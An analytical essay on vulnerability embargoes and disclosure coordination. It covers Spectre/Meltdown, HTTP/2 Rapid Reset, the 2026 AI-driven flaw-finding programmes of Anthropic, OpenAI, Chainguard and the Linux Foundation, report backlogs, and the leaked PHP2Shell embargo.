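Suppose a program accepts a position in a list from a user and checks that the position is not past the end before reading it. If the length of the list is slow to fetch, the processor guesses that the check will pass and reads the requested position early, even if it is far outside the list and holds someone else's secret. It then uses the secret value to choose which of two other items to load. When the length arrives, the processor discards the work, but the item it loaded stays in the *cache*, a small,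 fast memory on the chip. The attacker times the loading of each item. The faster one was already in the cache, which reveals one bit of the secret. The attacker repeats the process for the next bit.

Horn described three variants, which the other researchers grouped into two types, as Communications of the ACM explains. Spectre makes other programs leak their own data in the way just described. Meltdown lets an ordinary program read memory belonging to the operating system's core. It worked on most Intel processors and some ARM designs, but apparently not on any made by AMD, Intel's main rival.

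The attacks were slow but practical. On one Intel server chip, Horn read protected memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. In another test, a user with full control of a rented virtual machine read the memory of the physical server beneath it at about 1,500 bytes per second. This was a serious problem for cloud companies, whose business depends on isolating customers who share a server.

No company could fix Spectre and Meltdown alone. Chip makers had to change the code that runs inside their processors, operating system makers had to reorganise how their systems handle memory, and cloud companies had to install these updates on huge numbers of servers. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that it needs its customers to deliver updates to users because it mainly sells components.

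### From June to January

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017. Project Zero's usual 90-day deadline would have fallen on 30 August, but the team agreed to a later date after talking to the companies developing fixes. According to Reuters, AMD told Congress that Google had extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January. The final date gave the companies about 32 weeks.

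Other researchers were also finding the flaws. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria finished a working exploit on 3 December and emailed Intel immediately, according to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018). Nine days later, team member Michael Schwarz heard back and learned that Intel already knew and was desperately working on a fix. Horn credits ten researchers outside Google with reporting the flaws before publication, and the Daily Herald reported that they had worked sometimes independently and sometimes together.

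The flaws had been present in processors for more than two decades. Paul Kocher, one of the researchers who found Spectre, called the cluster of discoveries "a crazy coincidence", as quoted in Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*. It was probably less of a coincidence than it seemed, because Horn built on published research about how processors predict a program's next steps, which other specialists could also read. A constant r cannot capture how the chance of rediscovery can stay near zero for years and then rise sharply once research makes a flaw easier to see. A company that learns of a second finder halfway through an embargo should take it as a warning that a third may be close.

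These finders all reported to the companies and kept the embargo. The weak point was Linux, the free operating system that runs most cloud servers, because its developers work in public. Patches for Meltdown appeared in an open code repository weeks before the planned date. The patches made large changes to a sensitive part of the system, in a hurry and with little explanation. Willison (2018) quotes an observer who saw in them "the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

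Competition between members added another clue. The Linux protection slowed computers down, and AMD's processors did not need it. On 26 December an AMD engineer sent the Linux developers a patch that left the protection off on AMD chips. He justified it by writing that AMD's design does not let a program reach protected data by speculation. AMD had a good commercial reason to spare its customers the slowdown, but anyone who read the note knew roughly where to look for the flaw in Intel's chips.

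The technology site The Register broke the story on 2 January, according to Digital Trends' *Intel warned Chinese tech firms of security flaws before telling U.S. government*. Google and the other companies published the next day. Puranik, an engineer quoted by All About Circuits, said many people were still testing their patches because they had expected to have until 9 January.

The embargo still held for about 31 weeks, which surprised Willison because so many people and companies had to know. Under the invented rates, a 40-member embargo of that length has less than an 8 percent chance of holding. For an even chance, each member's weekly chance of leaking would have to be about 0.05 percent, a quarter of the invented rate. Large firms with professional security teams and confidentiality agreements may well be that reliable, but one case isn't enough to establish that.

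### Who knew, and who did not

Intel told companies in stages, starting with a core group that worked on the fixes. Once the fixes were far enough along, Intel gave details to certain customers, including computer manufacturers and cloud providers, on condition that they keep the details confidential until 9 January. Intel says it limited each notice to what the customer needed to apply the fixes.

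The largest companies had the most time to prepare. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reported that at least parts of Intel, AMD, ARM, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had known about the flaws since June. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which run the biggest cloud services, could prepare their servers before the news came out.

DigitalOcean, which competes with larger cloud companies, complained that Intel's strict embargo had limited its ability to work out how the flaws affected it, according to TechRadar's *US lawmakers grill Intel and company over the handling of Meltdown*. FreeBSD, a free operating system that many companies build into their products, said it learned of the flaws only in late December and could not yet say when its patches would be ready. Microsoft, by contrast, told several antivirus makers some weeks ahead because its Windows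 patch could clash with their products, according to Reuters.

US officials learned of Spectre and Meltdown from the news, because Intel did not tell US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team at the time, until 3 January, when the flaws were already public. CERT/CC also found out that day. Its staff had to write a public notice without time to study the flaws, and their first version advised users to replace their processors. They soon changed the advice to installing updates.

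The Wall Street Journal reported in late January that Intel had warned a small group of customers before it told the US government. MacSurfer names two Chinese companies among them: Lenovo, which makes computers, and Alibaba, which runs a large cloud service. Both fit Intel's description of the customers it told, since they could test the fixes and deliver them to users. But the Chinese government might have demanded the information from them. The Senate Commerce Committee (2018) wrote to the companies on 15 February that this raised the question of whether a foreign government or malicious actors could have exploited the flaws. The senators offered no evidence that anyone had. China's two-day reporting rule dates only from 2021, so a company that repeated Intel's choice today would face a clearer risk.

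### The companies answer Congress

On 24 January 2018 the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the chief executives of the seven companies. They acknowledged that flaws like these involve "challenging trade-offs between disclosure and secrecy", as The Hill's *House Energy and Commerce demands answers on Spectre and Meltdown cyber flaws* reported. But they wrote that the episode raised serious questions about cybersecurity embargoes in general, according to CyberScoop. They asked who had proposed the embargo, when the companies had told the government, and whether anyone had studied the embargo's effect on other firms and on critical infrastructure. They also asked why the companies had not warned health care organisations, manufacturers and energy companies, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018).

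The companies gave similar answers, which SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* summarises. They said that Project Zero had set the embargo after consulting the affected firms, that none of the seven had told US-CERT or CERT/CC before publication, and that the process had followed standard industry practice.

Intel made the fullest case for telling few companies about the flaws. It wrote that before the leak it had told only companies that could help it protect users. It argued that telling more people would not have produced fixes any faster and would have made an early leak more likely. It knew of no attacks that used the flaws, and it had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It reasoned that an attacker targeting critical infrastructure must first run code on the target machine, which most industrial control computers do not allow.

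This argument is reasonable when it comes to making fixes, and the model supports it, since a member that contributes nothing to the fix adds to n·l without shortening T. But advance notice also gives companies time to test and install a fix. Intel accepted this when it told computer makers and large cloud providers about fixes that already existed. DigitalOcean needed that time too, as did any hospital that has to check that its machines still work after an update. Including hospitals would be impractical, because there are thousands of them and no embargo of that size would last seven months. The case for including a smaller cloud company is stronger, because adding that one member protects many users.

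The fixes still needed a lot of testing after seven months. Intel told the committee that significant protections were already in place when the story broke, but on 22 January it had asked customers to stop installing its first processor updates because they made some machines restart unexpectedly. Wider notice might not have caught the fault, since computer makers and cloud providers had seen those updates early.

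The case for leaving out CERT/CC is weaker. Telling one experienced coordinator adds little risk of a leak, and CERT/CC's job is to find the other companies a flaw affects. Intel even listed CERT/CC's disclosure guide among the standards it had followed. The companies may have worried about CERT/CC's 45-day rule, but the rule has an exception for changes to the core of an operating system, so they could at least have asked for one. In its letter, Intel did not give this or any other reason for leaving CERT/CC out.

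Whether to tell the US government early is less clear-cut. With notice, officials could have prepared to protect federal computers and written accurate advice for everyone else. But governments also keep some flaws secret to use for spying, which is why researchers did the rediscovery studies. A company that tells one government early takes a risk similar to the one senators saw in telling Chinese firms.

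### The Senate hearing

The Senate Commerce Committee held its hearing, titled *Complex Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, on 11 July 2018. The five listed witnesses included Joyce Kim of ARM, Art Manion of CERT/CC and Donna Dodson of the government's standards institute, but nobody from Intel or Google.

John Thune, the committee's Republican chairman, had sent questions to 12 companies. He reported that only IBM had contacted the US government before 3 January and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC to help with coordination, according to MeriTalk. Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat, complained that Intel had been notifying its customers, including Chinese ones, for seven months before it told the government. "That's totally unacceptable," he said (Bay News 9, 2018). Nelson was right that Intel told customers first, but by Intel's account seven months was an exaggeration, because it told them only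 after it had developed the fixes far enough.

Senator Nelson thought companies had patched these flaws reasonably well but asked, "what about the next one?" CyberScoop described the problem before the committee as informing enough vendors to get a flaw fixed without spreading the news so far that it leaks. According to Nextgov's *Senators vexed by slow pace of Spectre/Meltdown disclosures* (2018), committee members wanted companies to change how they notify others.

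Thune and Greg Walden, the chairman of the House committee, then wrote to CERT/CC that failing to give timely notice to companies that must test patches extensively can significantly increase the risk. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee quotes in *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), they also raised concerns that imprecise language could give companies and users a false sense of security. CERT/CC's managing director replied on 26 July.

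The two chairmen called for improvements but did not propose banning embargoes or letting the government run them. The companies Congress questioned had been free to choose whom to tell about the flaws.

### An embargo that held

Some embargoes among competitors end on the planned day. In late August 2023, Google, Cloudflare and Amazon each noticed floods of traffic aimed at their customers' websites. The attackers were abusing HTTP/2, a protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. HTTP/2 lets a browser send many requests over one connection, and the server limits how many can be open at once. But a browser can also cancel a request immediately after sending it, and a cancelled request no longer counts towards the limit. An attacker could therefore send and cancel requests endlessly while the server did some work on each. Google measured a peak of 398 million requests per second.

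The three companies sell competing services, but they investigated the technique together and privately warned makers of web server software. The flaw, now known as HTTP/2 Rapid Reset, stayed secret for about six and a half weeks, until 10 October, when the companies published their accounts of it and several software makers released updates.

This embargo was easier to keep partly because it was shorter. Under the invented rates, forty members have about a 58 percent chance of keeping a secret for six and a half weeks, compared with 8 percent for thirty weeks. The work was also easier to hide. Google, Cloudflare and Amazon could protect their customers by changing their own servers, where outsiders could not see the changes. The companies that fixed Meltdown had to send their largest change through the public Linux repository, where a confidentiality agreement could not hide it.

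Keeping Rapid Reset secret was nevertheless strange, because attackers were already using it, and FIRST advises against an embargo in that case. The companies' best justification is that publishing without patches would have taught the technique to many more attackers. Meanwhile, the three companies' customers had protection that other websites did not, and site owners outside the group who were attacked in September had no public explanation for it.

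## The coalitions formed around AI models in 2026

With Rapid Reset and Spectre, the people who knew of a single flaw had to decide whom to tell. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, had to decide who could use a model it had trained that could find serious flaws in bulk. Exclusion does a firm more harm in this case. A firm outside an embargo learns of one flaw some weeks or months late, while a firm without access to the model can't search its own products as well as its rivals can search theirs.

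### Project Glasswing

The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which turned a Firefox patch into a working exploit in under an hour. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

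Anthropic did not release the model to the public because Anthropic had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It also expected other companies to build similar models within 6 to 12 months (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as possible first. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work.

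Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Three run large cloud services (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), and two sell security software (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks). The others are Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, and the network equipment maker Cisco. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The cloud companies compete with one another, as do the two security firms, and Google also competes with Anthropic.

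Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to these organisations. After the preview period they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, of which $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation and the rest went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

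Partners could scan their own code and open-source code, test compiled programs without seeing the source code, and stage attacks on systems to find weak points. In return, Anthropic asked them to share information and best practices with each other "to the extent they're able". Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, so it sets its own embargoes. In a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company says it publishes a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. For many unpatched flaws, it has already published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that is computed from the written details but doesn't reveal them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had them in April.

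### The confidentiality terms

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz. Anthropic said the partners had pushed for this because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about becoming targets if attackers learned they were taking part. If Alder, the router maker, had been a partner and had used Mythos to find the flaw in the shared library, the terms, read literally, would have let it warn Birch only if Birch was a partner too.

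Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected in a letter to Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He encouraged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. Other critics argued that the restriction could disadvantage smaller organisations.

Anthropic changed the terms in May and seems to have begun telling partners the week before Gottheimer's letter. Partners may now say that they take part. They may also share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they allow time for patches and withhold details that would help attackers.

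The new terms permit sharing but do not require it, so a partner that finds a flaw in a component a competitor also uses can choose not to warn that competitor. Quartz reported, however, that US banks with access were passing what they learned to community and regional banks that lacked it.

### From chosen partners to applicants

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including power, water, health care and communications companies. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, which is more than an attack on a router maker of Elm's size could affect. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands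 Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In August, Anthropic began offering the security abilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, through security companies' products. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) also describes a new $35 million fund of usage credits to help open-source developers fix flaws.

On 6 October Anthropic enlarged its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications, and said that Glasswing's members would move into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

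| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

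Every tier includes the newest Mythos models, with different safeguards. Elm could now apply for Defense Access, but would have to verify its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses controls such as multi-factor login. A firm that tests other companies' security can use its standing in the older institutions to qualify for Red Team Access, through a recent CVE credit, full membership of FIRST or a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority.

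Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, already reserved some models for selected organisations through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Turner (2026) reported in *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* that on 12 May the company added Daybreak, which pairs its models with its coding agent, Codex, to find and patch flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's programme, though access is still carefully controlled.

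In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers its general models with safeguards adjusted for defence. Daybreak Red adds models for vulnerability research and exploit testing, including the specialist GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026).

The first partners in OpenAI's Daybreak were Cloudflare, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Oracle and Akamai, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were also launch partners in Anthropic's Glasswing, so some of the largest security companies had access to restricted models from both labs.

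Smaller firms can benefit from OpenAI's models indirectly, because approved partners have been able to build them into their own security products since June. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that the model stays with the partner, so Elm could buy a scan of its routers without using the model itself. OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to help open-source projects turn findings into fixes. More than 30 projects had agreed to take part by June, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders.

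### Athena: fixes for members first

Many companies with access to these models find more flaws in open-source software than they can repair. In *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, Poireault (2026) reports that Quincy Castro, the security chief of Chainguard, recalled banks saying they had found flaws "they are not equipped to fix". On 15 June, Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software, launched Athena, a coalition that pools such findings and fixes the flaws. Chainguard (2026) named BNY, Cisco, Cloudflare, Corridor, DepthFirst, Docker, JPMorganChase, Kyndryl, LTM and PwC as fellow founders.

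Suppose Birch is a member and finds the flaw in the routers' shared library. It submits the finding through an encrypted portal. Chainguard merges duplicates, traces when the flaw entered the code and builds a private, repaired version of the library. In *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, Chainguard promises members this version 30 days before disclosure. Meanwhile, security and network companies in the coalition receive enough detail to block attacks on their customers. Finally, Chainguard passes the fix to Akrites, a separate coalition run by the Linux Foundation, which takes it to the library's maintainers.

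In this sequence, Birch can be running the repaired library before the maintainers have the fix. Openwall, by contrast, expects reporters to consider notifying the developers first and forbids members to ship a fix early. Elm, as a non-member, would get the fix on disclosure day, a month after Birch could first use it. Until then, Elm might have some protection if its network provider belonged to Athena.

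Athena also handles flaws that exist only in old versions of a library. Because the newest version is already safe, such a flaw often gets no CVE number, and users of the old version get no warning. Chainguard publishes a record that security scanners can read, and it makes patches for these flaws available to everyone on disclosure day. Its disclosures began on 28 September.

Athena had 28 members in November. At the invented rates used earlier for embargoes, 28 members would have about a 78 percent chance of keeping a secret for 30 days. Chainguard tries to limit how many companies know the details of each flaw. A security company that wants early notice must describe the software it cares about, the attacks it can block and the notice it needs. Chainguard's staff review every description by hand, as *Expanding Athena* explains, and a filter then sends details of each flaw only to companies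 whose description matches. But a member with the repaired library can compare it with the public version and work out where the flaw is, just as attackers could with Alder's patch.

### Akrites: a shared response team

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, launched Akrites on 25 June. Linux Foundation (2026) lists 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub as one. They include three frontier labs (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, the telecoms companies Ericsson and Vodafone, and several security firms, such as Chainguard. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, IBM, NVIDIA and Red Hat also joined.

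Each Akrites member contributes between one and ten engineers and pays a fee based on which of three tiers it chooses, with higher tiers bringing more benefits, according to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. The engineers and funding support a shared security response team that takes in reports, removes duplicates and checks the rest, repairs the flaws, and coordinates disclosure. The team's software builds on VINCE, which CERT/CC developed for its own cases, and adds AI models to merge duplicates and draft patches. Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, said in August that he had already received thousands of reports and expected the platform to start accepting automated ones in September.

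In *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, Akrites' founders argue for secrecy on the same grounds as the embargo formula, that every extra party who knows of an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. They call confidentiality "non-negotiable" but give no maximum length for an embargo, whereas Openwall allows 14 days and CERT/CC normally publishes after 45.

The founders also say they will judge success by how many systems have installed a patch. They promise to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers strike. That could mean giving some operators fixes early, as Xen does for its members, but the letter does not define who would qualify.

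Akrites plans to return fixes to each project on its maintainers' terms. If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and release a fix for the latest version. Chainguard expects this to be common. It estimates that coordinated disclosure might reach at most half of the affected projects, because many volunteers have left or do not answer.

### Does Akrites displace anyone?

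At the end of July, a discussion on Openwall's public mailing list, oss-security, moved from security reports at GNOME, a free desktop system, to an argument about Akrites. Eli Schwartz, one of the critics, had heard that Akrites would declare itself maintainer of last resort when projects did not fix their software "fast enough". Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, pointed him to the announcement, which limits the role to packages with no active maintainer.

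Wheeler was right about the text, but someone still has to decide when a maintainer counts as inactive. A volunteer who answers after two months could be judged either way. A mistake could be serious. In 2024 a user calling himself Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz, a widely used compression tool. He had become a maintainer after other accounts complained that the existing maintainer was too slow.

Another participant, Jeremy Stanley, shared some of the frustration with Akrites but did not think money was the main problem. Allbery (2026) quotes his view that the people with both the skills to judge private reports and deep roots in their communities are already too busy with other work. Akrites' donated engineers would help most by taking over checking and patching, which would leave maintainers with fewer reports to judge.

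On 4 August Veli (2026) asked whether Akrites repeated the work of the distros list and warned that parallel processes could fragment the community. Coopersmith replied that the two overlap only at the last stage and said he hoped Akrites would send fixes for software in operating system distributions through the existing list. He accepted that other software might need a different process.

Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, replied the same day, confirming that Akrites wanted to use established disclosure processes and was already looking at how to work with the distributions (Perron, 2026). He said that his team would normally check a finding and prepare a patch before disclosing it, and would try to involve maintainers early. This is a reasonable answer to Veli, but Perron gave it before the platform opened, so it describes what Akrites intended to do.

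Veli's worry applies to more than Akrites. Poireault counted at least five such initiatives announced within two months, including one from IBM and Red Hat and one from NVIDIA. In July the US government added Gold Eagle, a programme to build a national clearinghouse for vulnerabilities. Even the Linux Foundation's *FINOS Announces Intent to Form OSERA*, which introduces a coalition for the financial industry, warns that separate efforts risk fragmentation and new forms of lock-in.

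Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, argued that a flaw AI models can find is not really secret, so an embargo may only delay the fix. One person replied that publishing immediately, with a draft patch, would be better. Another disagreed with Corbet, saying that once the easy flaws are gone, even the best models need guidance from someone who knows the project well. In the embargo model, this disagreement is about r, the weekly chance of rediscovery. If Corbet is right, r is now so high for some flaws that even a two-week embargo would often fail.

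### Who decides on exclusion

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide alone who may use their restricted models. Chainguard also decides alone, but the findings it shares come from many companies. Akrites is a joint project of its members, several of which compete directly with each other.

| Programme | What non-members lack | Who decides | How a firm gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, until October | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Anthropic selects it |
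| Cyber Verification Program | Mythos models with looser safeguards | Anthropic, with US government review for the top tier | Application |
| Daybreak | Specialist security models | OpenAI | Application |
| Athena | Fixes 30 days before disclosure | Chainguard | Approaches Chainguard |
| Akrites | A place in the shared response effort | A group; the founding letter names no decision-maker | Contributes engineers and pays a fee |

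Glasswing was less of a one-firm project than the table suggests. The partners influenced the original confidentiality terms, which kept information from their competitors. Anthropic wrote that it expanded the programme in June after weeks of close work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but this does not show that the partners helped choose the new members.

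Athena has not announced any member vote on who joins. Some members submit findings, while others block attacks or help install fixes. Chainguard withholds the fixes for submitted findings from outsiders for 30 days. A firm that Chainguard refuses therefore doesn't get early access to fixes for flaws found by several companies, some of which may be its competitors.

Akrites publicly invites organisations to join if they contribute engineers or money to the security of critical open-source software, and non-members receive its fixes through the public projects. The main advantage of membership may be knowing about unpublished flaws, since engineers from member companies work on them. Akrites' founding letter has no rule like Openwall's against telling colleagues elsewhere in the company about them, so it leaves open whether an engineer on loan from Cisco may warn Cisco's product teams.

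## Whether coordination keeps up when AI finds the flaws

Akrites and Athena offer to check and repair the flaws that AI models find in bulk. Whether they can keep up depends on how fast maintainers repair flaws compared with how fast reports arrive, and on how fast other people find the same flaws while they are still secret. Figures from 2026 allow a rough estimate of both.

### Where the reports pile up

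Someone who finds a flaw has to check that it is real and report it to the maintainer. The maintainer writes and releases a patch, and users then have to install it. Anthropic counts flaws at most of these stages for its own programme, in which Claude models search open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
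| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The largest backlog is at the first step, where about 28,400 candidate flaws had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer. Six security firms reproduce each candidate, judge its severity and write the report, and Anthropic says this human checking limits its pace. The firms confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed, so most of those still waiting are probably real too. But the firms count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it.

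Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws to maintainers, and it attributes much of the gap to limited capacity. It sent another 3,225 reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers asked it to.

Maintainers had acknowledged at least 3,000 flaws that they had not yet patched. In May some of them asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Genuine reports take more work than bad ones because maintainers have to write, test and release a fix. In January 2026 the cURL project ended its paid reward scheme because of a flood of poor AI-written reports. By the spring, according to Christopher Robinson of Akrites, the number of genuine findings had become the main burden.

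Other projects and coalitions publish less, but their reports are similar. Poireault reported in September that messages to OpenSSL's security inbox had risen from about nine a month to roughly 70. Robinson estimated that 30 percent of the reports sent to Akrites in its first two months were duplicates, but he gave no count of patches. In a statement the Linux Foundation published in June, Endor Labs, a founding member of Akrites, said that fewer than 5 percent of recently validated open-source flaws had a patch. Endor Labs sells security software, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, but Anthropic's figure for May was only slightly higher.

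### How fast the backlog grows

If A reports arrive each week and maintainers patch R of them, a backlog of B reports will be B + (A − R)·T after T weeks. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves an early count that lets us estimate A and R. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97. By 2 November, 23.4 weeks later, it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629.

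A = (5,087 − 1,596) / 23.4 ≈ 149 reports a week

R = (629 − 97) / 23.4 ≈ 23 repairs a week

The backlog therefore grew by about 126 flaws a week, from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 repairs a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent nothing more. To stop the backlog growing, they would have to repair flaws about six and a half times as fast.

These rates are approximate because the November count covers more Claude models than the May count, and Anthropic can count only the patches it has noticed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the company removed many reports in November that duplicated its other findings. The May count probably still included such duplicates, so new reports may have arrived a little faster than 149 a week. The backlog also includes both severe flaws and minor ones that a busy maintainer can reasonably leave for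 later.

Patches take time, and the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent. But many flaws still remain unpatched past Anthropic's 90-day limit. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of that group would still have had no known patch more than five months later, or somewhat less if many were duplicates. When a flaw passes the limit without a patch, Anthropic has to choose between publishing it and keeping it secret for longer.

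### Several tools, one flaw

In the embargo formula, r is the weekly chance that an outsider finds the flaw, which the earlier examples set at 0.3%. Suppose AI tools raise it to 5%. If ten members each have a 0.2% chance of leaking in a week, the embargo's weekly chance of failure rises from 2.3% to 7%. The chance that it holds for 30 weeks is then exp(−0.07 × 30), or about 12%, compared with about 76% for four weeks.

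| Length of embargo | 10 members, r = 0.3% | 10 members, r = 5% | 40 members, r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| 4 weeks | 91% | 76% | 59% |
| 13 weeks | 74% | 40% | 18% |
| 30 weeks | 50% | 12% | 2% |

Nobody has measured r for AI tools, but evidence suggests it has risen. In May Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. If Akrites' 30 percent of duplicates meant that 30 percent of flaws had attracted a second finder within two months, r would be about 4% a week. This estimate is rough because one person can report a flaw twice and AI users concentrate on popular libraries. Like the older studies of rediscovery, it also leaves out criminals who find the same flaws.

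VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, expects other researchers to find many of the flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue, and worries about how many of them attackers will find first. Anyone with a comparable model could plausibly find many of the same flaws.

### How the PHP embargo broke

PHP is a programming language used by about 70 percent of the websites whose server-side language is known. In October 2026 its developers patched two related flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker without an account run code on a server. In the more serious one, a request that hit its memory limit at certain points could leave PHP with half-built data, which it later treated as complete.

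A PHP developer had found the first signs of this in 2024, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody knew how to turn it into an attack, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The security team, which decided by consensus, could not agree. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

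On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and a third company, Wiz, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. Within two weeks, at least three companies had found a problem that no outsider is known to have reported in the previous two years. Their searches were partly connected, since Calif was auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. That makes the episode more typical of AI rediscovery, because many people now use similar tools on the same important code.

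The embargo lasted about ten weeks. With ten members and r at 5%, the formula gives an embargo an even chance of lasting that long. On 17 October, four days before the patches, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, 2026). Amazon could not tell whether the attempt would have worked on real systems (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026), so the attempt is weak evidence that attackers had a working exploit.

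The flaws leaked on 20 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) describes a post on the forum Hacker News that gave their CVE numbers and claimed that they went back to PHP 5. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. It deleted the video, but copies circulated and sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). Early the next day, by the Foundation's account, Chainguard broke the embargo by publishing software images that contained the fix. Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch in advance. It did not respond to Greig's questions.

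The Foundation objected that attackers could study Chainguard's fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for one. If the Foundation's account is right, Chainguard, which runs Athena, released a secret fix early, and the firms that hand their findings to Athena have reason to ask how that happened.

PHP released its patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day, and mass exploitation attempts began soon after the release. Two days later someone published another PHP flaw that lets attackers run code. The project was still preparing a fix for that flaw on 19 November, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026).

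Members did most of the visible damage here. Calif was a finder and Chainguard an approved recipient, though nobody has publicly identified the source of the forum post. Rediscovery instead showed the PHP team that several outsiders could now find a flaw it had left unresolved for two years.

### Getting the patch onto machines

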